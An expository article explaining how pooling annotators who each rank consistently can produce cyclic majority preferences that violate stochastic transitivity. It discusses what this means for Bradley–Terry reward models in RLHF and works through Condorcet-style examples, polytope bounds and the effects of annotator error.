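# How pooling consistent annotators can produce cyclic preferences

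## Comparison probabilities, transitivity and pooled annotators

Much of what researchers know about preferences comes from pairwise comparisons, in which a person sees two options and picks one. Psychologists and economists have collected such picks for gambles, consumer goods and drawings of rectangles, and AI developers now collect them for answers written by language models. They usually then pool everyone's picks to rank or score the options. Even if each person ranks the options consistently, the pooled picks can form a cycle, in which most favour A over B, most favour B over C, and most favour C over A. This is known as Condorcet's paradox in voting theory, and it violates a condition that probability theory calls weak stochastic transitivity. Such cycles matter for AI because the standard method of learning from human preferences gives each answer a single score, and no set of scores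 can place A above B, B above C, and C above A.

### From a single pick to a probability

Suppose an annotator, someone who judges model outputs for a dataset, reads answers A and B to the same question and has to say which is better. The choice probability p(A,B) is the probability that the annotator chooses A. The annotator must choose one of the two, so p(B,A) = 1 − p(A,B). Davidson and Marschak (1958), in *Experimental Tests of a Stochastic Decision Theory*, used this notation for one person who faces the same pair repeatedly. They noted that experimenters normally force a choice, which makes the two probabilities add up to one, instead of testing whether they do. A subject who refused to choose would have been a problem for the theory, but their subjects complied.

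In a forced-choice comparison, an annotator who has no preference between two answers still has to pick one, so the data records a preference that the annotator did not have.

He and Natenzon (2023) point out in *Moderate Utility* that the same number can also mean two different things. In studies of consumer demand, p(A,B) is the proportion of a population that prefers A. In psychology, it usually describes one individual who sometimes picks A and sometimes B. So a value of 0.7 may mean that seven people in ten always pick A, or that everyone picks A seven times in ten. Much of the trouble with pooled data comes from confusing these two meanings.

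A strict ranking orders options from best to worst without ties. Three options have six possible strict rankings. Forced choices between them can form eight patterns, since each of the three pairs can go either way. Six of these patterns match the strict rankings, and the other two are cycles, one in each direction. A strict ranker is a person who always chooses according to one strict ranking, so all of that person's choice probabilities are 0 or 1. Consistent annotator is a broader term that also includes people who follow a single ranking or score but make random errors.

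### Three grades of transitivity

Ordinary transitivity says that whoever prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. Once choices vary, "prefers" needs a definition, and the obvious one is that A is preferred to B when p(A,B) is above one half. Three versions of transitivity follow. All of them start from p(A,B) ≥ 1/2 and p(B,C) ≥ 1/2, for any three options in any order, and they differ in what they require of the remaining pair:

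- weak stochastic transitivity: p(A,C) ≥ 1/2
- moderate stochastic transitivity: p(A,C) ≥ the smaller of p(A,B) and p(B,C)
- strong stochastic transitivity: p(A,C) ≥ the larger of p(A,B) and p(B,C)

Take p(A,B) = 0.6 and p(B,C) = 0.8. The value of p(A,C) then decides which conditions hold.

| p(A,C) | Weak | Moderate | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | holds | holds | holds |
| 0.70 | holds | holds | fails |
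| 0.55 | holds | fails | fails |
| 0.45 | fails | fails | fails |

(He and Natenzon work with a slightly stricter moderate condition, under which p(A,C) must exceed the smaller value unless all three probabilities are equal. No finite dataset could reveal the difference.)

Only the last row contains a cycle. A beats B with probability 0.6, B beats C with probability 0.8, and C beats A with probability 0.55, since p(A,C) is 0.45. In Davidson and Marschak's form of the test, weak transitivity fails when p(A,B), p(B,C) and p(C,A) are all above one half or all below it, provided there are no exact ties.

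Sensible people often violate strong transitivity. He and Natenzon retell an old example in which a child cannot decide between a bicycle and a pony. The child is then offered a second bicycle, identical except for a bell. The child would certainly choose it over the first bicycle, but still hesitates between it and the pony. Strong transitivity would require the child to choose the bicycle with the bell over the pony just as certainly. Tversky and Russo found the same pattern in a 1969 experiment that asked prison inmates in Michigan which of two rectangles had the larger area. Two of the rectangles were equal in area and split the choices evenly. A third, slightly larger, was chosen 85% of the time over the one with a similar shape but only 67% of the time over the other, because differently shaped things are harder to compare. Moderate transitivity still holds here, since 67% is above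 50%. It also holds in a study of female túngara frogs choosing among male calls, where strong transitivity again fails.

Weak transitivity is much less demanding. It allows p(A,C) to be 0.51 even when p(A,B) and p(B,C) are both 0.95, because it depends only on which side of one half each probability falls. *Is Complexity the Problem?* (2026) describes weak stochastic transitivity as the transitivity of the preference relation defined by majority choice. *Testing transitivity of preferences on two-alternative forced choice data* (2010) gives an equivalent statement in terms of scores. Weak transitivity holds exactly when one can give every option a number such that p(A,B) is at least one half if and only if A's number is at least as high as B's. If data fail this condition, no scoring can agree with the majority on every pair, whatever formula connects scores to probabilities.

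### Putting annotators together

Let a population consist of K types of annotator. Type k supplies a share w_k of the judgments, the shares add up to one, and p_k(A,B) is that type's own choice probability. The pooled choice probability is the weighted average:

p(A,B) = w_1 p_1(A,B) + w_2 p_2(A,B) + … + w_K p_K(A,B)

If 70% of the judgments come from people who pick A with probability 0.9 and 30% from people who pick it with probability 0.2, the pooled probability of picking A is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.69. Annotators are weighted by how many judgments they make, so one who completes ten times as many comparisons as a colleague has ten times the influence. The formula also assumes that each type of annotator contributes the same share of judgments on every pair, which may not hold in a real labelling project.

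For strict rankers, each p_k(A,B) is 0 or 1, so the pooled probability is the total share of the types that rank A above B. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, recommend this mixture model for studying choice and apply it to individuals as well as groups. For example, an academic adviser always picks the meeting place nearest to where she has just taught. Her ranking of the places changes with the day of the week, but it is consistent at any given moment. The same calculation applies whether the rankings come from one person on different days or from different people in one dataset.

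Averaging hides who disagreed with whom. An average of 0.69 could come from the two groups above or from a uniform population that finds the pair fairly close. Averaging also handles each pair separately, so the formula for p(A,B) does not include p(B,C) or p(A,C), even though transitivity is a condition on all three pairs together.

### The Bradley–Terry model and reward models

To get from comparisons to scores, most work on language models relies on a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. The Bradley–Terry model gives each option one score r and sets

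p(A,B) = exp(r(A)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))] = 1 / [1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B)))]

The right-hand side is the logistic function of the score difference. Equal scores give a probability of one half, a lead of 1 gives about 0.73, and a lead of 3 gives about 0.95. The probability depends only on the difference, so adding the same constant to every score doesn't change it.

The model can also be written in terms of log-odds, the logarithm of p(A,B)/p(B,A), which equals r(A) − r(B). Log-odds therefore add along a chain of options, which means that odds multiply. If p(A,B) = 0.6, the odds are 1.5 to 1, and if p(B,C) = 0.8, they are 4 to 1. The odds that A beats C must then be 6 to 1, a probability of about 0.86. Bradley–Terry thus fixes the value of p(A,C), whereas the transitivity conditions only set a minimum. The model always satisfies the strong condition, because A's lead over C is the sum of two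 leads that are zero or more, so it cannot be smaller than either. The inmates' judgments of rectangles violate that condition, so they do not fit a Bradley–Terry model even though they contain no cycle. A cycle is a more serious problem than a failure to fit the model.

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt x and a response y and returns one score, r(x,y). *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2025) describes the standard way of using one, reinforcement learning from human feedback. Developers show annotators pairs of responses to the same prompt and record which response each annotator picks. They then fit the network by maximum likelihood, adjusting it so that the Bradley–Terry formula assigns as high a probability as possible to the recorded picks. Finally, they train the language model to maximise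 the average reward of its responses minus a penalty. The penalty is τ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model's distribution over responses has moved from that of a reference model. A small τ lets the language model move far from the reference model to increase its reward.

This procedure has no variable for the person who made the judgment. If A beats B in 69 comparisons out of 100, that pair contributes 69 log p(A,B) + 31 log p(B,A) to the log-likelihood, whether the 31 picks for B came from one group that consistently prefers B or from occasional mistakes by all the annotators. Shuffling the annotators' names would not change the fitted scores. Liu and colleagues describe this as an implicit assumption that preferences are homogeneous across individuals.

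There are understandable reasons for leaving out annotators' names. A developer who wants one model for all users needs one score per response, and with a separate score for each annotator, the developer would still have to decide whose score should count. There is also little data for estimating the personal ranking of an annotator who sees only a small fraction of the prompts. And the homogeneous assumption is roughly right on some tasks. If the question is whether a piece of code runs, disagreement is mostly error, and averaging over many annotators is a good way to reduce it. The assumption is much harder to defend where people want different things from an answer, such as brevity or detail, and the likelihood treats both kinds of disagreement alike.

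### Where the problem comes from

In 1785 the French mathematician the Marquis de Condorcet described how majority preferences can form a cycle even when every voter's ranking is transitive. According to *Probabilising the consumer* (Lenfant, 2018), Nicholas Georgescu-Roegen introduced choice probabilities into economics in 1936 to describe a single consumer who hesitates, and other economists almost entirely ignored the idea until the 1950s, when experiments on choice became fashionable.

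May (1954), in *Intransitivity, utility, and the aggregation of preference patterns*, applied aggregation to a single person's preferences. May argued that utility theory cannot describe many real preferences even approximately, because utility requires transitivity and people's observed preferences are sometimes cyclic, as one should expect when they judge by numerous criteria. Someone who prefers whichever option wins on more criteria is using majority voting, with criteria in place of voters.

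By 1958 Davidson and Marschak were testing weak and strong transitivity on individual subjects, using terms they credited to a colleague named Vail. Two years later Block and Marschak proved that a set of pairwise choice probabilities can come from some distribution over strict rankings exactly when it can come from a random utility model. In such a model, each option's value varies from one choice to the next, and the person chooses the option with the higher value at the time. Pairwise probabilities alone therefore cannot show whether a pool contains many people with different fixed rankings or copies of one person whose tastes vary.

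Psychologists nevertheless continued to use weak stochastic transitivity as a test of individual rationality, most famously Amos Tversky in 1969, who took its violation as a sign that a person's preferences were intransitive. Regenwetter and colleagues object that the test applies majority rule to a person's own repeated choices, and so is subject to Condorcet's problem. The objection also applies to annotation, where the repeated choices come from different people. An annotator who always follows a strict ranking satisfies even strong stochastic transitivity, as does one whose errors follow a Bradley–Terry model. Pooling such annotators can still produce probabilities that violate weak stochastic transitivity.

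## How groups with strict rankings produce a cycle

A pool of strict rankers needs at least three groups to form a cycle. If there are two groups of unequal size, the larger one decides every pair, so the pooled majorities match its ranking. If the two groups are equal in size, every pair they disagree on is tied. With three groups, a cycle is possible because each group can be smaller than a majority.

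### Three groups and three options

Suppose every annotator ranks three answers, from best to worst, as ABC, BCA or CAB. The shares of annotators with these rankings are a, b and c, respectively, so a + b + c = 1.

People could easily hold such rankings. Suppose answer A is the most accurate and C the least, B is the shortest and A the longest, and C is the friendliest and B the least friendly. Annotators who care only about accuracy then rank the answers ABC, those who care only about brevity rank them BCA, and those who care only about friendliness rank them CAB.

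On each pair, one group disagrees with the other two. Only the BCA group puts B above A, only the CAB group puts C above B, and only the ABC group puts A above C. The pooled choice probabilities are therefore:

- p(A,B) = a + c = 1 − b
- p(B,C) = a + b = 1 − c
- p(C,A) = b + c = 1 − a

All three are above one half, and the pooled preferences form a cycle, exactly when a, b and c are all below one half. The opposite cycle, in which B beats A, C beats B and A beats C, is impossible because it would need three shares above one half.

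If the groups are equal in size, each probability is 2/3. Liu and colleagues use this case as their example of a preference that no reward model can capture. Unequal groups can also produce a cycle, for example when 45% of the annotators rank the answers ABC, 30% rank them BCA and 25% rank them CAB.

| Comparison | Who favours the first option | Pooled choice probability |
|---|---|---|
| A with B | ABC (45%) and CAB (25%) | 0.70 |
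| B with C | ABC (45%) and BCA (30%) | 0.75 |
| C with A | BCA (30%) and CAB (25%) | 0.55 |

A different pair of groups forms the majority in each comparison, so every group is in the majority twice and in the minority once. Even the largest group loses to the other two on C against A. No annotator agrees with all three majorities, because that would require a cyclic preference.

### When all six rankings occur

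A real pool will usually include the other three rankings of A, B and C as well. Let a′ be the share of annotators who rank the answers CBA, the reverse of ABC. Likewise, let b′ be the share for ACB, the reverse of BCA, and c′ the share for BAC, the reverse of CAB. Then:

- p(A,B) = a + c + b′
- p(B,C) = a + b + c′
- p(C,A) = b + c + a′

Liu and colleagues prove that the pool is cyclic if and only if these three sums are all above one half or all below it.

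When the three lines are added, a, b and c each appear twice and a′, b′ and c′ each appear once. All six shares sum to 1, so the total is 1 + (a + b + c). A cycle from A to B to C and back to A needs a total above 1.5, so more than half of the annotators must hold one of the rankings ABC, BCA and CAB. Meeting this condition doesn't guarantee a cycle. If 60% of the annotators rank the answers ABC, there is no cycle, whatever the rest prefer.

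Whether a cycle persists when other annotators join the pool depends on how they rank the answers. Suppose that the 45/30/25 population makes up 80% of a pool and the remaining 20% is spread evenly over all six rankings. The newcomers split evenly on every pair, so each probability moves towards one half but stays above it. The probabilities become 0.66, 0.70 and 0.54, which still form a cycle. Suppose instead that the newcomers make up only 10% of the pool but all rank the answers ACB. They prefer A to C, which was the closest comparison, and p(C,A) falls from 0.55 to 0.495. The pool then has a transitive majority order, ABC.

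With more than three options, a cycle can be longer, but Liu and colleagues show that looking for cycles of three is enough if no pair is tied, because any set of options that contains a cycle also contains a three-cycle. For example, in a loop of four, A beats B, B beats C, C beats D and D beats A. If C beats A, then A, B and C form a three-cycle. If A beats C, then A, C and D do. In a longer loop, comparing the first and third options either reveals a three-cycle or allows the second option to be dropped, which leaves a loop one step shorter. Repeating this comparison eventually produces a three-cycle.

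### Shares as votes

This is Condorcet's paradox with annotators in place of voters. The pooled probability p(A,B) is the share of the vote that A would receive in a two-way contest with B, so a pool satisfies weak stochastic transitivity exactly when its majority preferences are transitive. The 45/30/25 population is equivalent to an election with 100 voters whose majority preferences form a cycle.

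Each annotator's weight in the pooled data is proportional to the number of judgments they supply, so three people are enough to produce the running example if they supply 45%, 30% and 25% of the judgments on every pair.

One person can also produce a cycle. In a story told by Regenwetter and colleagues, an adviser always picks the nearest meeting place, and she teaches next to a different one of three places on Mondays, Wednesdays and Fridays. Offered each pair of places 30 times, she chooses the alumni center over the library 20 times, the library over the coffee shop 20 times, and the coffee shop over the alumni center 20 times. Her three teaching days act like three voters with equal votes, each ranking the places by distance.

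The equal case also shows why choosing a fairer voting rule does not settle a cycle. Sprumont (2025), in *Randomized collective choices based on a fractional tournament*, observes that when three two-thirds majorities form a loop, no rule that treats all voters alike and all options alike can pick a single winner. If a rule picked A, one could rename A as B, B as C and C as A. The data would be the same as before, but the rule would now have to pick B. Sprumont therefore lets the group choose at random.

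### Violations short of a cycle

The same three rankings can also produce pools that violate only the more demanding transitivity conditions.

| Shares of ABC, BCA and CAB | p(A,B) | p(B,C) | p(A,C) | Conditions that fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60%, 40%, 0% | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.60 | strong |
| 55%, 25%, 20% | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.55 | strong and moderate |
| 45%, 30%, 25% | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.45 | strong, moderate and weak |

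In the 60/40 pool, everyone prefers B to C, but 60% put A first and 40% put it last. Strong transitivity would require everyone to prefer A to C, because everyone prefers B to C, but the 40% who put A last prefer C to A. The moderate condition just holds, because p(A,C) equals the smaller of p(A,B) and p(B,C).

Once all three groups are present, the moderate condition always fails. Suppose the ABC group has more than half of the pool, so that there is no cycle. Then p(A,C) is a, p(A,B) is a + c, and p(B,C) is a + b. The last two are larger than a however small the minorities are. With shares of 98%, 1% and 1%, p(A,B) and p(B,C) are both 0.99 and p(A,C) is 0.98, a violation that would be hard to detect.

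All three pools in the table fail the strong condition, so no Bradley–Terry scores can reproduce any of them exactly. Scores can still put the options in the majority's order for the pools in the first two rows, but not for the 45/30/25 pool.

### The triangle inequality

Strict rankers can produce cycles, but only weak ones. A single strict ranking can't agree with all three steps of the cycle "A over B", "B over C" and "C over A", because it would then be a cycle itself. It also can't disagree with all three, because it would then be a cycle in the other direction. So it agrees with one or two. The rankings ABC, BCA and CAB each agree with two steps, and their reverses each agree with one.

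For one strict ranker, p(A,B) + p(B,C) + p(C,A) is simply the number of steps that the ranker agrees with. A pool's total is the weighted average of its members' totals. Since each member's total is 1 or 2, the average must lie between them:

1 ≤ p(A,B) + p(B,C) + p(C,A) ≤ 2

This is the triangle inequality. Psychologists often write the upper limit as p(A,B) + p(B,C) − p(A,C) ≤ 1, which is equivalent because p(C,A) = 1 − p(A,C).

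The inequality limits how strong a cycle can be. Three numbers that add up to at most 2 cannot all be larger than 2/3, so the weakest step of a three-cycle is at most 2/3. The three equal groups reach this limit. No step can be unanimous, because the other two are each above one half, which leaves less than 1 for the third. Two steps can both come close to 0.75, but only if the third is barely above one half.

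A longer cycle can have much larger majorities. Suppose annotators are split into 100 equal groups that rank 100 options in the same order, except that each group starts at a different point and wraps around at the end. Every option then beats the next with probability 0.99, and the last beats the first with the same probability. But some of the options in such a cycle always form a shorter cycle with smaller majorities. With five options, A to E, and five groups, each step of the full cycle has probability 0.8, but A, B and D also form a cycle, in which A beats B with probability 0.8, B beats D with 0.6, and D beats A with 0.6. *Tournaments determined by three and five voters* (Chindelevitch and Harutyunyan, 2026) states the general result that if a pattern of majorities contains any cycle, at least one of its majorities is no larger than two thirds. A developer who knew that every annotator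 was a strict ranker could therefore rule out cycles of any length if every pair was decided by more than two thirds.

Neither weak stochastic transitivity nor the triangle inequality implies the other, as Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober (2026) note in *Benchmarking Large Language Model Rationality Using Measurement Axioms*. Regenwetter and colleagues illustrate the difference with a second adviser, who chooses A over B 90% of the time, B over C 90% of the time and A over C 70% of the time. Most people would find this adviser more sensible than the first, and the choices satisfy weak stochastic transitivity. But they violate the triangle inequality, because if they came from a changing strict ranking, A would have to beat C at least 80% of the time (0.9 + 0.9 − 1 = 0.8). The first adviser's choices satisfy the triangle inequality but fail weak stochastic transitivity.

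A pooled cycle with a total of at most 2 is therefore not evidence that any annotator is inconsistent. If the total is above 2, strict rankers alone did not produce the data. Annotator errors or sampling noise might have, and telling them apart takes a statistical test.

### The linear ordering polytope

With three options, a pool is a point in a cube with coordinates p(A,B), p(B,C) and p(C,A), each between 0 and 1. Six of the cube's corners are the strict rankings, and the other two, (1,1,1) and (0,0,0), are the perfect cycles. A pool of strict rankers is a weighted average of the six ranking corners, so the possible pools fill the solid with those corners as its vertices, which is called the linear ordering polytope. The same definition works for any number of options, with one dimension for each pair and one vertex for each ranking.

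The triangle inequality completely describes the three-option polytope. It cuts a pyramid with a volume of 1/6 off the cube at each of the two cyclic corners, which leaves 2/3 of the cube. Weak stochastic transitivity removes a small cube with sides of 1/2 and a volume of 1/8 at each of these corners, which leaves 3/4. *Testing transitivity of preferences on two-alternative forced choice data* compares the two remaining volumes to show that the mixture model is more restrictive than weak stochastic transitivity.

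The pools that matter here lie inside the polytope but violate weak transitivity. In each of the two small cubes, they form a corner piece with a volume of 1/48, or 1/24 in total. That is one sixteenth of the polytope. It is also only a sixth of all the cyclic points in the cube. The other five sixths, such as a loop with 0.9 at every step, are out of reach for strict rankers. (These fractions are volumes and not frequencies, since real pools need not be spread evenly over the cube.)

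With five options there are ten pairs, so the cube has ten dimensions and 1,024 possible patterns of majorities. Only 120 of these are rankings, so weak transitivity leaves about 12% of the volume. The polytope fills only 5%, and the two regions overlap in 2.88%. The majorities therefore contain a cycle in roughly two fifths of the five-option polytope, compared with one sixteenth for three options. With five options, 95% of the conceivable data would contradict a model of randomly varying preferences, even though the economists Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden objected in 1995 that such a model is difficult to reject.

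For up to five options, the triangle inequalities and the rule that probabilities lie between 0 and 1 fully describe the polytope. Sprumont credits this result to Dridi, who also proved in 1980 that it fails for six or more. Five options have 20 triangle inequalities to check, two for each of the ten triples. The full description has 910 inequalities for six options and 87,472 for seven. For eight options, the polytope has 40,320 vertices, but only a lower bound is available for the number of faces, each of which has its own inequality. *Extended Formulations for Order Polytopes through Network Flows* (2017) gives that bound as 488,602,996.

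One can still test whether a set of probabilities lies inside without listing the inequalities, by searching for a mixture of rankings that reproduces it. Chang, Saito and Zhu (2026) show the limits of this search in *Alternative Computational Formulations for Testing Discrete-Choice Random Utility Models*. The general problem, which includes choices from larger menus as well as pairs, is NP-hard, so no method is likely to be fast for large numbers of options. For pairwise data on 35 options, the existing method can take more than seven days. One of their algorithms is often at least 100 times faster on pairwise data, but it can handle at most 35 options with 32 gigabytes of graphics memory.

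### What the pooled numbers reveal about the groups

A mixture that fits may not be the right one. In Sprumont's example, all three pairs are tied, which could mean that half the population ranks the options ABC and half CBA, or that half ranks them ACB and half BCA. With three options, the mixture is unique if and only if the point lies on the surface of the polytope.

The 45/30/25 population is on the surface because its probabilities add up to exactly 2. Someone who knew only that strict rankers had produced the probabilities 0.70, 0.75 and 0.55 could work out all three groups and their sizes. In the pool with 20% evenly spread newcomers, the probabilities add up to 1.90, so 90% of the annotators must hold ABC, BCA or CAB, but the probabilities don't determine the share of each ranking. For example, a population with 46% ABC, 24% BCA, 20% CAB and 10% CBA would give the same three probabilities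 as this pool.

In *Uncovering latent consensus in heterogeneous populations*, Aledo, Domínguez and colleagues (2026) try to recover groups from pooled probabilities alone, for cases where privacy rules or the data format hide individual answers. In their running example, option 1 beats each of the others with probability 0.9, options 2 and 3 tie, and both beat option 4 with probability 0.9. The best single ranking is 1234. Their method can explain the data exactly with three groups, in which 50% rank the options 1234, 40% rank them 1324, and 10% rank them 4321.

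But a population without that minority could produce exactly the same pooled probabilities. Suppose 30% of annotators rank the options 1234, 50% rank them 1324, 10% rank them 2341 and 10% rank them 1423, so that nobody holds the reverse ranking. The pooled data show that 10% of annotators disagree with the rest on most pairs, but finding out whether they are the same people each time requires knowing who made each judgment.

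### Any pattern of majorities is possible

With more options, strict rankers can produce more complex patterns than a simple cycle. In 1953 D. C. McGarvey proved that for any pattern of pairwise majorities, some group of strict rankers produces exactly that pattern, however many cycles it contains and however they are arranged.

The proof adds two voters for each pair of options. If X should beat Y, one voter ranks X first, Y second, and the other options after them in some fixed order. The second voter ranks those other options first, in reverse order, followed by X and then Y. Both voters prefer X to Y, but they disagree on every other pair, so their votes on those pairs cancel out. Once voters have been added for every pair, the required winner of each pair leads by two votes.

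For three options in a cycle, the recipe adds voters with the rankings ABC and CAB for the pair A and B, BCA and ABC for B and C, and CAB and BCA for C and A. Two voters then hold each of the three rankings, which gives Condorcet's population again, with majorities of 2/3.

The majorities shrink quickly as the number of options grows. The recipe uses two voters for each of the n(n − 1)/2 pairs of n options, or n(n − 1) voters in total, and all but two of them cancel out on any pair. The winning option's probability is therefore 1/2 + 1/[n(n − 1)], which is 0.583 for four options, 0.511 for ten and 0.5001 for a hundred. At 0.5001, it would take over 90 million comparisons of a single pair to be reasonably sure which option was ahead.

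Better-chosen populations can produce much larger majorities than McGarvey's recipe. Alon proved in *Voting paradoxes and digraphs realizations* that every pattern on n options has a population in which each pair is won with probability at least 1/2 + 1/(16√n). For a hundred options, this guarantees about 0.506, which about 25,000 comparisons could detect. Alon also showed that the guaranteed margin above one half cannot improve by more than a constant factor. For almost all patterns on a large number of options, every population that produces the pattern has some pair whose majority exceeds one half by no more than a fixed multiple of 1/√n. Such a population must therefore be nearly evenly split on some pairs, even though a three-cycle within the pattern may have majorities of up to two thirds.

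The limits are milder for small sets of options. Chindelevitch and Harutyunyan (2026), in *Tournaments not inducible by five voters*, report that every cyclic pattern on up to seven options can have majorities of at least 2/3 on all its pairs. On eight options, 96 patterns can reach only 13/20 on all pairs. These 96 also show why the triangle inequalities stop being sufficient. Setting every majority in such a pattern to exactly 2/3 makes each cyclic triple add up to 2 and every other triple to 5/3 or 4/3, so all the triangle inequalities hold, but no mixture of strict rankers can produce those majorities.

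According to Chindelevitch and Harutyunyan, three voters can produce every pattern of majorities on up to seven options, and five voters can produce every pattern on up to twelve, though not every pattern on 22. The result for three voters also holds for three groups of unequal size, provided each has less than half of the pool. Any two of the groups then form a majority, just as any two of three voters do. For example, groups of 45%, 30% and 25% can produce any pattern of majorities on seven options, given the right three rankings.

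## How random error and uneven assignment change the result

Strict rankers never make mistakes, but real annotators misread answers, hesitate over close calls and sometimes guess. Labelling projects also rarely show every pair of answers to the same mix of people. Random error usually weakens a cycle, but it can create one. It also lets two groups form a cycle without a third. Uneven assignment can produce a cycle of any strength.

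### Annotators who make random errors

Random error does not by itself create a cycle if all annotators share the same scores. *Social Choice Random Utility Models of Intransitive Pairwise Comparisons* (Makhijani and Ugander, 2018) proves this for models, including Bradley–Terry, in which each option has a fixed score plus random noise drawn independently from the same distribution. The difference between two such noise terms is as likely to be positive as negative, so the option with the higher score wins more than half the time, and the majorities follow the order of the scores.

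A cycle can arise only if annotators' scores differ. In *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026) study a pool in which each annotator follows a Bradley–Terry model with their own scores. A group with scores r picks A over B with probability σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ is the logistic function, and the pooled probability is the average over the groups.

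Take three equal groups with the rankings ABC, BCA and CAB, and suppose that each gives its favourite a score of c, its second choice 0 and its last choice −c. Two of the groups put A ahead of B by c, while the BCA group puts B ahead of A by 2c. The pooled probability is

p(A,B) = [2σ(c) + σ(−2c)] / 3

and the other two steps of the loop have the same value.

| c | Annotator picks first choice over second | Annotator picks first choice over last | Pooled probability of each step |
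|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.622 | 0.731 | 0.505 |
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.881 | 0.527 |
| 2 | 0.881 | 0.982 | 0.593 |
| 3 | 0.953 | 0.998 | 0.636 |
| 5 | 0.993 | 1.000 | 0.662 |

As c grows, the annotators behave more like strict rankers and the pooled probability approaches 2/3. It stays above one half for every positive c, so this kind of error weakens the cycle without removing it. With t = tanh(c/2), the pooled probability at each step of the cycle exceeds one half by exactly t³/[3(1 + t²)], which is about c³/24 when c is small. Halving a small c therefore reduces this excess to about an eighth. At c = 0.5, an annotator still picks a favourite over a last choice 73% of the time, but detecting the cycle would take roughly 45,000 comparisons of each pair.

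The limit of 2/3 also applies to any mixture of Bradley–Terry annotators. A Bradley–Terry annotator chooses with the same probabilities as someone who draws a new strict ranking for each comparison, so the triangle inequality still holds. Finite scores give every ranking some chance of being drawn, so the three probabilities always add up to less than 2. Dong and colleagues illustrate their model with a loop of exactly 2/3 at each step, which their annotators can approach but never reach.

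Some errors have nothing to do with how close the options are. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, add guessing to the Bradley–Terry model. With probability α the chooser picks at random, and otherwise follows the scores, which gives

p(A,B) = α/2 + (1 − α) σ(r(A) − r(B))

If every group guesses at the same rate, each pooled probability moves the same fraction of the way towards one half, and no majority reverses. If the strict rankers in the 45/30/25 population guess 20% of the time, the pooled probabilities are 0.66, 0.70 and 0.54, the same as when evenly spread newcomers made up 20% of the pool.

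Guessing rates that differ between groups have a larger effect, because guessing reduces a group's influence. A group of strict rankers with share w that guesses at rate α affects the majorities as though its share were w(1 − α). Suppose the 45% who rank the answers ABC never guess, while the other two groups guess 30% of the time. Those two groups then pick C over A with probability 0.85, so p(C,A) falls to 0.55 × 0.85 ≈ 0.47 and the cycle disappears.

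Guessing can also create a cycle. In a pool with shares of 60%, 20% and 20%, the ABC group decides every pair as long as it makes no errors. If its members guess half the time, they pick their preferred answer with probability 0.75, and the pooled probabilities become:

- p(A,B) = 0.6 × 0.75 + 0.2 = 0.65
- p(B,C) = 0.6 × 0.75 + 0.2 = 0.65
- p(C,A) = 0.6 × 0.25 + 0.4 = 0.55

Carelessness in the largest group has turned a transitive pool into a cyclic one.

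### Why averaging probabilities differs from averaging scores

Across the three rotated groups, each answer gets scores of c, 0 and −c, so all three answers average zero. Comparing these averages would give a tie for every pair. The cycle comes entirely from the shape of the logistic curve, which is steep in the middle and flattens towards 0 and 1.

At c = 2, the two groups that prefer A to B each pick A with probability 0.881, which is 0.381 above one half. The third group prefers B twice as strongly, but its probability of picking A is 0.018, only 0.482 below one half. The strengths of preference cancel out (2 + 2 − 4 = 0), but the differences from one half do not (0.381 + 0.381 − 0.482 = 0.280). Averaged over the three groups, the probability of picking A is 0.093 above one half. Every step of the loop has two moderate preferences in one direction and one strong preference in the other,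 which shifts the pooled probability too little to offset them.

If probability were a straight-line function of the score difference, p(A,B) = 1/2 + m[r(A) − r(B)], pooling could never create a cycle. The average probability across groups would be 1/2 plus m times the difference between the average scores, so the average scores would fit the pooled data. The line can only apply to a limited range of scores, since probabilities cannot go below 0 or above 1. A curve that flattens at both ends avoids this limit, but pooling can then create a cycle.

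Averaging log-odds instead of probabilities would also keep the pooled preferences consistent with a single score for each option. A Bradley–Terry annotator's log-odds equal the difference between two options' scores, so the average log-odds equal the difference in average scores. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) compares averaging probabilities (linear pooling) with averaging log-odds (logarithmic pooling) for probability forecasts. Logarithmic pooling gives more influence to a forecaster who considers an outcome very unlikely, and it typically performs better on real forecasts. This doesn't establish which method is better for preferences, because they don't turn out right or wrong as forecasts do. Logarithmic pooling also requires each annotator's probability, which can't be obtained from a single pick.

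Another option is to ask each annotator for probabilities over the whole set of answers, which standard preference data doesn't include. *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation* (2024) proves that a family of rules for pooling such distributions is equivalent to combining the annotators' rewards into one reward per answer. The proof assumes the Plackett–Luce model, which extends Bradley–Terry to choices among more than two options. A single distribution over all the answers gives each answer one number, so it cannot produce a cycle.

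A common psychological model of decision-making offers one explanation for the flattening. In *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026) assume that an annotator accumulates noisy evidence until it reaches a threshold b for one answer or the other. The evidence drifts at a rate v, the difference in utility between the answers. If one choice is coded as +1 and the other as −1, the average choice is tanh(bv). With b = 1, doubling v from 1 to 2 raises this average only from 0.76 to 0.96, because the annotator was already choosing the same answer most of the time. The stronger preference mostly makes the annotator decide faster.

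Echenique and colleagues use response times to recover the average utility difference, even if each anonymous annotator makes only one choice. Their estimator came close to the true average on synthetic data and performed well on an existing dataset of choices between earlier and later payments. Estimates from choices alone remained biased regardless of the amount of data. The method assumes that all annotators share a threshold, and standard preference datasets for language models do not record response times.

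Without such extra information, pooled choices can favour an answer with a lower average score. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which 90% of annotators prefer one response by half a point, and the other 10% find it offensive and score it 10.5 points lower than the alternative. Its average score is 0.6 points lower, but it wins 56% of the comparisons. Shirali and colleagues prove that no method can reliably recover the ranking by average score from anonymous comparisons. One of their proofs starts with any population, adds indifferent annotators, and scales up everyone else's scores to keep the averages the same. As the indifferent share grows, the data become almost indistinguishable from coin flips, whatever the ranking by average score.

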